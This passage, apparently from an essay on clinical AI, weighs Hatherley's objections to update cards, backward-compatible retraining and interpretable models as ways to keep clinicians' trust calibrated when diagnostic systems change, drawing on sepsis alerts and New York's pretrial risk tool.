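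His second proposal is dynamic model reporting, in which developers tell users about changes after every update. An "update card" might include the new accuracy figures, changes in the patients the model learned from, new limitations and biases, and changes to the error boundary. It might also include whether the system now diagnoses a condition more readily than before.

Hatherley doubts that developers could keep such cards up to date if a system changed every other day. Users would also struggle to keep up, because a clinician with 20 cases a week would see only about six with each version, far too few to learn where it fails.

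He also objects that the cards would describe a model's general characteristics without explaining how its reasoning had changed. This seems a less serious weakness than he suggests for someone deciding whether to follow advice. The doctor in the readmission example would know when to start checking again if a card included the sentence "This version makes more mistakes on elderly patients." The descriptions that helped people in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment didn't explain why a system failed either. Finding the groups in which new errors occur is the harder task.

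The third remedy is to make updates more compatible, for instance with the retraining penalty described earlier. Hatherley points out that this tends to reduce the gain in performance that was the reason for updating. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, however, the first improvements in compatibility reduced that gain only slightly.

He also notes that a compatibility score requires agreement about which answers are right. Sepsis has no universally accepted definition or test. Suppose the old version raised an alert for a patient and the new version does not. If the patient had sepsis under one definition but not under another, the change is a new error by the first definition and a correction by the second. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore give the same update different compatibility scores.

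Because each remedy has serious limits, Hatherley concludes that hospitals and other high-stakes users may often do best to prefer interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow from input to output. Researchers dispute how often such models are less accurate. Hatherley argues that some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if doctors and the system made better decisions together, and that only evidence from actual use can settle the question.

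Judges can recalculate the score from New York's tool by hand, which makes it about as interpretable as a model can be. Yet they came to agree with its recommendations less often, even though its accuracy held up, and they still seemed to count criminal records twice. These results don't refute Hatherley, because judges may have had other reasons to depart from the tool, and some may never have looked at it. But the results suggest that hospitals couldn't rely on an interpretable model alone to keep clinicians' expectations up to date. Clinicians would also need time to study each new version and a clear account of which patients it treats differently.
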